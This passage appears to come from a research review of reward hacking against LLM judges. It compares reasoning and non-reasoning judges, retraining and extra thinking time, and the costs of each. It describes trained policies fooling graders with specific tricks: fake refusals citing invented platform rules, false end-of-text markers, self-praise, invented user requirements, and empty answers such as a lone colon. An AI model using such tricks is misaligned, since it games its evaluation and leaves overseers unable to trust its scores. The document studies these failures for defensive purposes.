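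**Judges without reasoning.** All three policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but their gold scores fell after an early peak. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty at four strengths with the largest judge, and none helped.

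The 14-billion-parameter judge also received a list of criteria for each instruction, written by the gold grader. This made it more accurate, but policies still exploited the judge in much the same way.

**Judges with reasoning.** Policies trained against the four- and eight-billion-parameter reasoning judges again earned almost the maximum score from those judges. This time their gold scores rose too, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Policies trained against the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher gold score than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart, but their gold scores then declined.

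The judges' agreement with the gold grader on stored answers would not have predicted these outcomes. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last two judges in the table learned to reason through GRPO alone, without imitating the gold grader's reasoning.

| Judge | Agreement with gold grader | Policies' gold scores |
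|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after a peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria | 89.7 | Fell after a peak |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |

The policy trained against the judge with the highest agreement in the table learned to exploit it, while training with the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which had one of the lowest agreement scores, led to high gold scores. The test measured agreement on 738 stored answers by other models, which did not include the strange answers that a policy learns to write after hundreds of training steps.

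### What the high gold scores meant

The high-scoring Llama policy, trained against the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, had learned the fake refusals described earlier. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of its outputs by hand and found that it used the strategy consistently. Judged on the gold scores alone, reasoning would look like a solution to reward hacking.

In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented platform rule against writing text. It then added a marker suggesting the answer had ended, a note approving the refusal, and the wording of the rule. The gold grader had instructions to treat any content designed to win a high score as very poor. But in its written reasoning, the grader accepted the rule as real, concluded that the refusal complied with it, and found nothing adversarial,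 and it gave the response 9 out of 9.

The deception also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which scores the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing each answer with one from a fixed rival model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and close behind OpenAI's o3, and 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama family scored 36.4% and 8.2%, respectively. The policies that started from Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark, so the deception did not transfer in every case.

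Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold grader on 90.0% of stored comparisons and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge again exploited it, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge earned high gold scores. On Arena-Hard-V2, the policy trained with the reasoning judge reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on technical prompts, behind only o3 on both.

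The policy did this with a related set of tricks. It inserted false end-of-text markers, repeatedly praised its own answer, and added requirements that the user had never stated but that its answer happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked the rival answer down for missing them.

These findings change what we can conclude from the gold score, but a falling score is still good evidence of reward hacking. The alternative is that a small judge recognised improvements that its much stronger teacher mistook for faults, which is unlikely. The conclusion that the non-reasoning judges failed therefore still holds.

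A rising gold score is much weaker evidence, because answers that both graders overrate also raise it. The experiment supports the claim that reasoning judges resist exploits the gold grader can detect, but it does not show that they train better policies.

The gold grader was itself a reasoning model, much larger than the training judges and set to high effort. The policy learned to fool it without ever training against it, which is direct evidence that a long chain of reasoning does not by itself protect a grader.

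Some of the improvement may still have been real. The published example of a fake refusal comes from step 1,100, after the rapid rise in gold scores. The slower gains before step 700 could reflect better answers, and a developer who stopped training at that point might have kept them. The late rise would also fit Lyu and colleagues' account of exposure, since a pattern as unusual as a refusal that cites an invented rule must be rare at first. Reading answers from every stage of training would show when the refusals began to spread.

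Mahmoud and colleagues got more encouraging results by training directly against gpt-oss-120b, the stronger of their two judges, on medical questions. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b kept improving until its last checkpoint. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

That result favours a strong reasoning judge working from specific criteria, but it does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two judges also differ in size and training. The reported medical scores stop around step 450, well before the stage at which Liu and colleagues' policies began scoring much higher. When strong judges compared the answers without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answers, even to those of the policy trained with the stronger judge. The trained policy's answers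 covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

### How much thinking, and what else changed

Liu and colleagues also set the gold grader to low, medium or high reasoning effort and trained a separate eight-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning it produced at each setting.

| Effort | Average reasoning per verdict | Agreement with gold grader | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
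| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 | 125,000 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 | 165,000 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 | 164,000 |

Policies trained against the low-effort judge earned high rewards from it sooner and hacked it more severely. Policies trained against the medium-effort judge were stronger, especially the one based on Qwen2.5, but their gold scores were lower on average than those of policies trained against the high-effort judge.

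The judges differed in their weights as well as their thinking time, so the apparent steady benefit may not come from thinking time alone. The low-effort judge also had about a quarter fewer training examples, because Liu and colleagues kept only the answers on which the gold grader reached the same verdict at the lower setting as at high effort. This probably removed many of the difficult answers from that judge's training.

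The medium-effort and high-effort judges had almost the same number of examples, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference between them. But if the best policies won by deceiving the gold grader, that difference in gold score may partly reflect more successful deception. The finding that a judge with only 43 tokens of reasoning was easy to exploit is better supported.

Judges that learned to reason by GRPO alone wrote out reasoning before every verdict, but policies exploited them much as they had exploited the non-reasoning judges. An off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched on did little better. It soon gave higher scores to the policies trained against it, while their scores from the gold grader improved only slightly. Writing out some reasoning was therefore not enough, and the successful judges had also learned from the gold grader how to reason.

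Liu and colleagues conclude that small judges need detailed supervision of their reasoning as well as their scores. This is plausible, since imitating a stronger model's checks should teach a small judge to catch more faults.

Another explanation is that the judges copied the gold grader's weaknesses. A policy that learns to fool a close copy of the gold grader will probably fool the original too, so the gold score rises. If the judge reasons differently from the gold grader, the policy learns to exploit errors that the gold grader doesn't share, and the gold score falls. If so, a high gold score partly measures how closely the judge resembles the gold grader.

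GPT-4.1's verdicts are some evidence against this explanation. GPT-4.1 played no part in training the judges but still wrongly favored the same answers, so the weakness cannot be wholly specific to gpt-oss-120b. However, both explanations could be true, and the published gold scores are not enough to tell them apart. A developer could test them by having people compare answers that the two kinds of run produce before fake refusals appear.

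### One judge with different thinking budgets

To measure how much thinking time contributes, a developer could keep one judge's weights and prompt fixed and train copies of the same policy against it, giving the judge a different reasoning budget for each copy. People or an answer checker would then assess the results. No published study appears to have done this during policy training.

Several studies come close to testing this. *RM-R1* tested a 14-billion-parameter judge with token limits from 512 to 8,192 and found that accuracy rose with the limit. But it trained a separate judge for each limit, as Liu and colleagues did, and tested the judges on stored answers. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* keeps one judge and changes only its effort setting, but it studies how well the judge predicts rewards.

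Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also kept the judges' weights fixed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, and their results are a warning. They began with a collapsed training run in which the policy had stopped solving problems and was writing short phrases such as "Solution", which its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted as correct. They then gave a range of judges ten such empty answers, including a blank space and a lone colon, on five sets of questions with reference answers.

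Two of the judges were tested both with direct verdicts and with a majority vote over five verdicts that each followed written reasoning. The table shows the average share of empty answers that each judge accepted.

| Questions | 7B judge, direct | 7B judge, reasoning and votes | 72B judge, direct | 72B judge, reasoning and votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed school and university subjects | 9.0% | 34.6% | 51.4% | 5.3% |
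| General reasoning | 15.2% | 23.9% | 62.3% | 34.5% |
| School arithmetic | 12.8% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| High-school competition maths | 22.1% | 51.6% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Olympiad-style maths | 3.9% | 4.2% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| All five | 12.6% | 40.4% | 66.8% | 50.9% |

More computation made the smaller judge worse on every set. It helped the larger judge on three sets and hurt it on two. Since reasoning and voting changed together, we can't tell from the table which one caused these results. Voting alone can make a bad judge worse. For example, if each verdict independently has a 60% chance of accepting an empty answer, a majority of five accepts it 68% of the time.

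The same study includes a rough comparison with retraining. Another team had fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter model on 160,000 labelled verdicts about ordinary answers, and the resulting judge accepted only 1.1% of the empty answers. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 training examples of answers cut off after their first sentence and labelled as wrong, which lowered the rate to 0.1%. None of the ten test answers appeared among the added examples. Retraining the small judge thus nearly eliminated this flaw, while reasoning and voting tripled the rate at which it accepted empty answers.

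This comparison gives retraining an advantage, because the added examples closely resembled the flaw being tested. The empty answers were also fixed in advance, so no policy could search for other answers that the retrained judge would accept. The result still shows that developers cannot assume more thinking makes a given judge safer, and should measure its false-positive rate at each thinking budget before using the judge as a reward.

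Lyu and colleagues' experiment would suit the missing test. One of their judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a reasoning model, but they ran it with reasoning switched off, and it accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer on 85% of problems. Researchers could repeat the audit and the policy training with reasoning switched on, which would give the judge more time to think without changing its weights, and measure the effect with the experiment's rule for checking final answers.

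## What extra thinking can and cannot correct

In the tests with empty answers, more reasoning helped one judge and harmed another. Whether extra thinking is worth trying depends on why a verdict is wrong, which a developer can investigate by looking for the smallest change that corrects it. If the grader rejects a bad answer after thinking longer, the original verdict was a slip. If it rejects the answer only after writing down its own solution first, reading the answer had misled it. If it applies its criteria correctly and still accepts a bad answer, the criteria have a gap. If only a reference answer corrects the verdict, the grader lacked the knowledge to judge. A wrong verdict can have more than one of these causes.

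### Slips

One criterion in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. Suppose an answer mentions only the rise in plasma volume, and the grader credits the whole criterion. More careful checking would have prevented this mistake, because the omission is plain from the text and the grader's instructions say to give credit only when every part is present.

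A common error is to accept one required part of a criterion and overlook another. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 criteria that a training judge had credited and the whole hidden panel had rejected. This error was the largest group, at 33%. The stronger of the two training judges gave about a seventh as many wrong credits, with nearly the same proportions of each type of error. But it was a different model, so this doesn't show that the weaker judge would have caught its errors with more time to think.

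The judges normally assessed all of a question's criteria in one call, and one sample had about 26 criteria per question. A small check tested whether closer attention would help by having the judges assess each criterion separately, but this changed their agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points. The check used answers from models that had not trained against the judges, so it may understate the benefit for answers that exploit half-met criteria.

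Better evidence comes from running judges with their reasoning switched on and off. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which picked the better of two stored answers. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge can check the intermediate steps. It did little for questions about safety or factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some cases where reasoning made the verdict worse, the judge had considered things irrelevant to the task. Larger models had less to gain because their verdicts without reasoning were already better.

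Retraining can also correct slips that recur in a recognisable form, as half-met criteria do. Their share of the errors barely changed during training, so labels collected early would still apply to later mistakes, and a grader could learn from those labels to check every part of a criterion.

The wrong total of 31 in the school arithmetic problem is harder to fix by retraining the grader on more labels. The grader can learn from a label that 31 is wrong for that problem, but the next faulty answer will contain a different sum and a different mistake. Extra thinking is the more natural fix for such errors, because a grader that gives its verdict in a single token has little room to work out a new sum, however many labels it was trained on.

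### Errors from reading the answer first

A judge may accept a wrong solution to a problem it can solve itself. In Zhou's self-play experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model trained on its own verdicts. When the judge's pass rate had reached 94%, accuracy was still near 20%. The judge was accepting 91% of the wrong answers, although it could solve 93% of the same problems itself.

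Zhou tested changes to the judge on a sample of 128 problems. The ordinary judge accepted 89% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When instructed to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9%. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if they matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

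Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown a finished answer rates how plausible it looks. In the arithmetic problem, a judge that reads a fluent solution ending in 31 can easily follow the same steps to the same total, even if it has instructions to recalculate. If it must first commit to a total of its own, the verdict becomes a comparison of two numbers. The judge accepts 31 only if it has also arrived at 31. More generally, if the judge works independently of the policy's answer, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

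$$\mathrm{FPR} \le 1 - s,$$

where $s$ is the share of these problems that the judge solves correctly. With $s = 0.93$, the limit is 7%. The judge with instructions to recalculate exceeded this limit tenfold, so its supposedly independent calculation must have depended on the answer it had read.

The comparison changed both the order of work and the rule for accepting an answer, so it does not fully isolate the effect of the order. The sample was also small, with about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% means that roughly one was accepted. But a larger test supports the result. The judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the policy's answers, and accepting the answers that matched the judge's let through about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

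Extra computation without this change of procedure helped much less. Zhou combined judges from three model families and accepted an answer only if all three did. The ensemble still accepted 55% of wrong answers in one run, where independent errors would have given 47%, and 65% on average over three runs. Training a policy against the ensemble raised the ensemble's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, and also made a larger judge that had played no part in training easier to fool.

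For the training reward, Zhou used the version in which the judge never sees the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, which prevented the exploitation. However, the runs lasted only two rounds, and the policy's accuracy at arithmetic stayed flat.

**When writing a solution first fails.** The limit of $1 - s$ offers little protection when the judge cannot solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by generating 16 programs for each problem and selecting those the judge preferred. Zhou then subtracted the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests from the share that the judge passed. When the judge wrote its own solution first, this gap fell from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with eight billion parameters. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly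 wrong.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a similar threshold when they gave 11 judges their own earlier answers as references. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this worked better than ordinary reasoning only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions correctly themselves. Lin and colleagues expect the threshold to vary between tasks. The method can also introduce mistakes, because a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct answer that doesn't match it.

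The method also needs an answer that the judge can match against its own. Two good short stories will have almost nothing in common, so a judge learns little by writing its own first. It could instead commit to a list of what the user asked for before reading the response. That might have helped it catch the policies that invented requirements and then met them, but Zhou leaves such extensions to future work.

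It is less clear whether retraining would fix this kind of error. After self-play, the wrong answers were shorter and cleanly laid out, and their mistakes were in the arithmetic, so a retrained judge would have few surface signs to learn from. It might learn to reject the current mistakes but still accept new ones. The exact-match labels needed for retraining could also serve as the reward, which would make the judge unnecessary on these problems. Retraining makes more sense if it teaches the judge to solve each problem before comparing answers.

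### Misleading records of an agent's work

Judges that assess AI agents have a related weakness in that they can be misled by an agent's written reasoning, which they usually see along with its actions and screenshots. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine judges on 800 records of web tasks, including versions with misleading reasoning but the same actions and screenshots. Judges passed failed tasks substantially more often when the reasoning was misleading.

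The study then gave some judges more computation. In one condition, taking the majority of 32 verdicts instead of four reduced the rise in false positives by 8 to 12 points for the judges Pixtral-12B and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's rise fell from about 93% to 84%. These percentages appear to be relative increases, because the study elsewhere gives GPT-4o's rise in the same condition as 27 percentage points, or 94%. If so, eight times as many verdicts lowered GPT-4o's false-positive rate only from about 56% to 54%.

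Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 more. Raising its thinking budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens cut the rise from about 36% to 22%. In another condition, the rise fell from 23% to 12% by 4,000 tokens but was no lower at 8,000, and the benefit shrank at larger budgets. The gains diminished or were inconsistent, and false-positive rates remained high even with the most computation.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first is hard here, because it would have to carry out the web task itself. Hiding the agent's reasoning removes the source of the error, but also information that helps the judge interpret the actions. Without it, the share of genuine successes that judges recognised fell by up to 13 percentage points. Warning judges about misleading reasoning had a similar effect. The study concludes that such measures mostly make judges stricter, without making them better at telling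 success from failure.

Retraining is a plausible alternative, because a careful labeller can check what happened using the actions and screenshots. The study suggests training judges on misleading examples but did not test this. It also did not train agents against the judges, so its results cover only fixed records, not what an agent might learn to write.

### Gaps in the grading criteria

Suppose a question about a medicine comes with ten equally weighted criteria, nine for facts the answer should include and one for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer includes five of the facts and scores six out of ten. A longer answer includes eight but recommends a dangerous dose, so it scores eight. The grader has applied every criterion correctly, so more thinking would not change the scores, and training would reinforce the dangerous answer.

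Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the criteria they used for training. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, and less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. Medical answers nearly tripled in length during training with the stronger judge. The share of criteria for including things that the policy met rose from 28% to 42%, but it became slightly worse at avoiding faults.

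Without the criteria, the three strong judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of questions. When given the criteria, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8%, so the reversal came from the criteria. The trained policy lost the most in conciseness, which fell by 2.9 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.9.

In the comparison without criteria, however, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. Most developers of a medical assistant would agree with that preference, but it probably widened the gap between the two results. The analysis also shows that longer answers and more errors accompanied the gains on the criteria, but it does not prove that the imbalance caused them.

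A stronger training judge still reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.3 points with the weak judge to about one point in the medical runs, and from 1.7 to 0.3 points in the science runs. A stronger judge prevents the policy from earning credit for criteria it hasn't met, but it cannot penalise a fault that the criteria leave out.

Retraining the grader to apply the same criteria more accurately would have the same limit. Retraining it on people's preferences between whole answers could correct more, since those preferences can reflect errors and padding that no criterion covers. But the labellers would have to notice the false claims, and a long answer with many claims takes more work to check.

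A developer can also rewrite the criteria without retraining anything. Mahmoud and colleagues propose giving faults more weight, adding criteria for specific failures and updating the list during training, but they tested none of these. In the counselling experiment, penalties added during training improved the outside benchmark score, which is some evidence that updating the criteria works.

### Facts the grader does not know

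In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A policy earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for declining. The judge usually had no reference answer, so reliable grading depended on its own factual knowledge.

One judge, a nine-billion-parameter model with a strict acceptance threshold, had particular trouble with the capitals of states that no longer exist, rejecting 11 of the 12 correct training answers about them. After training, the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When Yue and Vance prevented it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital 94% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers.

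The judge in this case had some relevant knowledge but was uncertain. It gave Rome a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold for accepting an answer was above 98%. With a lower threshold, it would also have accepted more wrong answers. At the default setting, the trained Llama policy gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for a policy trained on the answer key.

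A majority vote of five judges did not help, because the judges made the same mistakes. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers, and the two policies then declined to give 85% and 95% of the capitals they had been able to name. When the first judge was given the reference answers, its policies declined none. These judges gave single-token verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer reasoning would have corrected the mistakes.

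In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models more time to answer factual questions without access to outside sources. Most showed no consistent gain in accuracy, and o4-mini's accuracy barely changed even when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers.

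With more reasoning, some models became more willing to guess. On one benchmark, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one example, it tentatively suggested a date, then invented supporting details until it was fairly sure. An AI grader that did the same would become more confident in its verdicts but no more reliable.

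There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question about an arbitrary fact, such as someone's birthday, which nobody could work out from the question. Let $W$ be the model's weights and $T$ everything it writes while thinking. Since the model produces $T$ from $W$ without consulting $A$,

$$I(A;T) \le I(A;W),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Thinking cannot add a fact that the weights don't contain. It can still help a model retrieve something it partly knows, and switching reasoning on at all sometimes helps even when more of it does not. The judge that was 96% sure of Rome might have benefited in this way.

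Retraining can help because labels add outside information. How far the benefit spreads depends on whether the grader doubts a whole category or lacks separate facts. To test the effect of correcting a category, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts into a fixed list and edited only the twelve about former states. With a moderately strict version of the list, the Llama policy declined 90% of the capitals it had known when all twelve were rejected, and 5% when all twelve were accepted. Retraining that removed the judge's doubt about former states should have a similar effect to accepting all twelve, and it might need few labels.

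Separate facts have no such shortcut, since learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's. Errors about them also do less damage outside the training questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only three points, because the policy had mostly memorised individual wrong answers. Where such facts matter, giving the grader a reference answer or a way to look them up is more direct than retraining it, which would require a labeller who already knows every fact.

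## What each approach costs

When retraining and longer thinking would both correct a grader's mistakes, the choice depends largely on cost. A developer pays for retraining each time they do it, while longer thinking adds a small cost to every verdict for as long as training lasts.

### Two cost formulas

If a developer refreshes the grader $R$ times during a run, the total cost is

$$C_{\text{refresh}} = R\,(n\ell + g + w + v).$$

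Each refresh needs $n$ new labels that cost $\ell$ each. Training the grader costs $g$, interrupting the policy's training costs $w$, and checking the new grader before use costs $v$. The cost $w$ includes GPUs standing idle during the pause and any policy training the developer discards and repeats.

Longer thinking costs

$$C_{\text{think}} = S\,m\,\Delta t\,c,$$

where $S$ is the number of training steps, $m$ the number of verdicts per step, $\Delta t$ the number of extra tokens per verdict and $c$ the price of a token. Only the extra tokens count, because a grader that answers immediately also has to run and read every answer.

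Doubling the length of a training run doubles the cost of both giving the grader more time to think and retraining it at regular intervals. A developer who retrains the grader only when a hidden check shows a problem may spend less on retraining.

Total grader training can grow faster than the length of the run if the developer keeps all the old labels. Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000 labelled pairs in each of four rounds. If training the grader on 1,000 pairs counts as one unit, using only the newest pairs each round takes four units in total, while using all the pairs collected so far takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Over $k$ rounds the totals are $k$ and $k(k+1)/2$, so twelve rounds would take 12 units or 78. Keeping all the data gave the best results, and the extra training is modest over a few rounds. A developer who plans dozens of rounds would probably have to train the existing grader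 further instead of starting again each time.

A larger grader raises both $g$ and $c$, and a larger policy raises $w$, but neither changes the price of a label. Harder tasks raise both $\ell$ and $\Delta t$ because people take longer to check the answers and the grader needs more reasoning.

Training time also depends on whether the judge scores answers one at a time or compares them in pairs. For a group of eight answers, individual scoring takes eight verdicts, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so they did not attempt larger experiments with it.

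### GPU-hours in a long training run

Liu and colleagues used Nvidia A100 GPUs and report enough about their hardware to put numbers into both formulas. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour.

| Work | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training the policy for 1,200 steps | 32 GPUs × 120 hours | 3,840 |
| Hosting the reasoning judge during that run | 32 GPUs × 120 hours | 3,840 |
| Training a non-reasoning judge | 8 GPUs × 10 hours × 1–2 passes through the data | 80–160 |
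| Training a reasoning judge, imitation stage | 8 GPUs × 10 hours × 2–3 passes | 160–240 |
| Training a reasoning judge, GRPO stage | 32 GPUs × 20–40 hours | 640–1,280 |
| Training a reasoning judge, both stages | 160–240 plus 640–1,280 | 800–1,520 |

Hosting the judge took as many GPUs as training the policy. The same GPU-hours would be enough to train a non-reasoning judge 24 to 48 times, or a reasoning judge two to five times. On these figures alone, retraining seems to take far less compute than extra thinking time, at least for a judge that doesn't reason.

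The comparison is rough because the 3,840 GPU-hours for hosting are an allocation, not measured use, and some of those GPUs may have been idle while the policy updated its weights. A non-reasoning judge would also need some hardware. The ten-hour figure for each pass covers judges of several sizes, with and without reasoning, although a pass through long reasoning texts should take longer than one through scores alone. Most importantly, the training figures exclude labeling, which required the gold grader to score about 164,000 answers before any of this training could start.

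The extra thinking can also be measured in tokens. The batch size was 1,024, with eight answers per prompt. If that means 1,024 prompts, each step needed 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 verdicts and the whole run needed about 9.8 million. If it means 1,024 answers, the token totals below are eight times too high.

| Reasoning effort | Tokens per verdict | Tokens over 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43.2 | 0.42 billion |
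| Medium | 200.3 | 1.97 billion |
| High | 981.6 | 9.65 billion |

High effort uses 23 times as many tokens as low effort. Going from low to medium adds 1.5 billion tokens, and going from medium to high adds another 7.7 billion. Before choosing high effort, it makes sense to check whether medium effort already removes the errors that matter.

Refreshing can take much less compute at a smaller scale. Wolf and colleagues ran all four rounds, including policy training, on a single A100 in about 35 hours per seed. Scoring the results with the gold grader took about 18 more hours. Checking can therefore take half as long as training, though a developer would need less scoring than this to approve a new grader.

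### The price of a label

Labels written by a language model cost one to two cents each. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of answers with an eight-billion-parameter model and had a 32-billion-parameter judge vote 32 times on each pair. At commercial rates from July 2026, each labeled pair cost \$0.0102 for general helpfulness and \$0.0194 for summaries. Judging accounted for about 99% of the cost in both cases, so a developer who already has the policy's answers would save almost nothing by not having to generate them.

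Each vote on a helpfulness pair used about 390 tokens, so one label took around 12,400, nearly 13 times as many as the high-effort judge used per verdict. This kind of refresh also uses extra thinking, but mostly on a thousand or so answers, and it relies on training to carry the result over to millions of others.

Human labels vary much more in price. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large set of training data for reward models, trained annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at a cost of \$0.10 to \$0.70. Banerjee and colleagues use \$1.30 for a crowdworker's label, an estimate based on the reported cost of a 2022 project.

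Expert labels cost even more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgements of legal work in about 242 hours, or just under five minutes per judgement. Their time was worth an estimated \$48,500, or about \$16 per judgement. The cost of individual judgements varies widely, because the estimate values some lawyers' time at \$125 an hour and others' at \$1,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that hires professionals to evaluate AI systems, advertises average pay of \$86 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute judgement would cost about \$7.

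Some comparisons take experts much longer than five minutes. Those in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from professional tasks such as reports and plans, took over an hour on average. At Mercor's rate, each would cost more than \$86, over 8,000 times the price of a model's label. An automated grader trained for *GDPval* agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. When a model comes that close, paying experts for every label is hard to justify, though a model that agrees with experts on ordinary work may still disagree with them on a policy's exploits.

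The price per label also leaves out fixed costs. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on his textbook, Lambert says that a typical contract for several batches of human data costs about \$500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and the supplier settle on a method. A developer without such an arrangement cannot simply order 1,000 labels in the middle of a run.

Paying for human labels doesn't guarantee that they're useful either. Banerjee and colleagues trained policies directly on several sets of human preferences. Policies trained on one set, which was inferred from votes on Reddit comments, did worse than the untrained model in all three model families.

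### How many refreshes the same money buys

To compare the two approaches in dollars, suppose each refresh uses 1,000 new labels to train the grader and 200 to check it. Retraining takes 160 GPU-hours, the upper figure for a non-reasoning judge. In November 2026, Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, listed A100 prices including \$1.99 an hour at Lambda, \$2.74 at Amazon and \$3.67 at Google. At Amazon's price, retraining costs \$438. Assume for now that the policy keeps training in the meantime, so there is no added cost from interrupting it.

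The cost of the thinking can be estimated from GPU rental or from token prices. Renting the 32 GPUs that hosted the judge would cost 3,840 × \$2.74 = \$10,522. Paying only for the extra tokens would cost \$738, because high effort used 9.2 billion more tokens than low effort over the run, and the price was \$0.08 per million output tokens for an eight-billion-parameter model, the same size as the judge, in the price list behind Banerjee and colleagues' figures.

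The break-even point is the number of refreshes that costs as much as the thinking:

$$R^* = \frac{S\,m\,\Delta t\,c}{n\ell + g + w + v}.$$

The table rounds it down to whole refreshes.

| Source of labels | Price per label | Cost of one refresh | Refreshes for \$10,522 | Refreshes for \$738 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | \$0.01 | \$451 | 23 | 1 |
| Trained annotators, quick comparisons | \$0.10–0.70 | \$558–1,278 | 8–18 | 0–1 |
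| Crowdworkers | \$1.30 | \$1,998 | 5 | 0 |
| Lawyers | \$16 | \$19,638 | 0 | 0 |

With expert labels, thinking is cheaper however the developer prices it. The whole \$10,522 would pay for one retraining and about 630 of the lawyers' judgements. With model labels, which approach is cheaper depends almost entirely on how fully the judge uses its GPUs. A commercial provider keeps its GPUs busy with requests from many customers, while a judge with its own GPUs may spend much of its time waiting for the policy. Most developers will fall between the two columns, so they should measure the judge's actual GPU use before deciding that thinking costs more.

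The hourly price of a GPU matters less because it affects both retraining and hosting. Across the three prices, the break-even stays at 23 or 24 with model labels and ranges from four to six with crowdworkers. Newer hardware would lower both costs. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a March 2026 price of \$2.80 an hour for the H100, which is faster than the A100.

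Pausing the policy's training changes the result much more. If its 32 GPUs sit idle for the 20 hours that retraining takes, the pause wastes 640 GPU-hours, four times as many as the retraining uses. This adds \$1,754 to the cost of each refresh. The break-even point against \$10,522 then falls from 23 refreshes to four with model labels, and from five to two with crowdworker labels.

Waiting for human labels can take even longer. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so 1,200 labels would take them about 67 to 101 hours. Keeping 32 GPUs idle for that long would cost between \$5,900 and \$8,800, many times the price of the labels. A developer can avoid this cost by giving the GPUs other work or by continuing to train the policy against the old grader, though continuing to train gives an exploit more time to spread.

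Restarting the policy is the largest hidden cost. Wolf and colleagues got their most robust results by returning to the starting policy in every round. In a run as large as the one by Liu and colleagues, repeating all 1,200 steps would take another 3,840 GPU-hours, as much as hosting the reasoning judge for the whole run. Returning to a copy saved 300 steps earlier would take 960 GPU-hours, or about \$2,630. Saving copies regularly and detecting exploitation early can therefore save more money than using cheaper labels.

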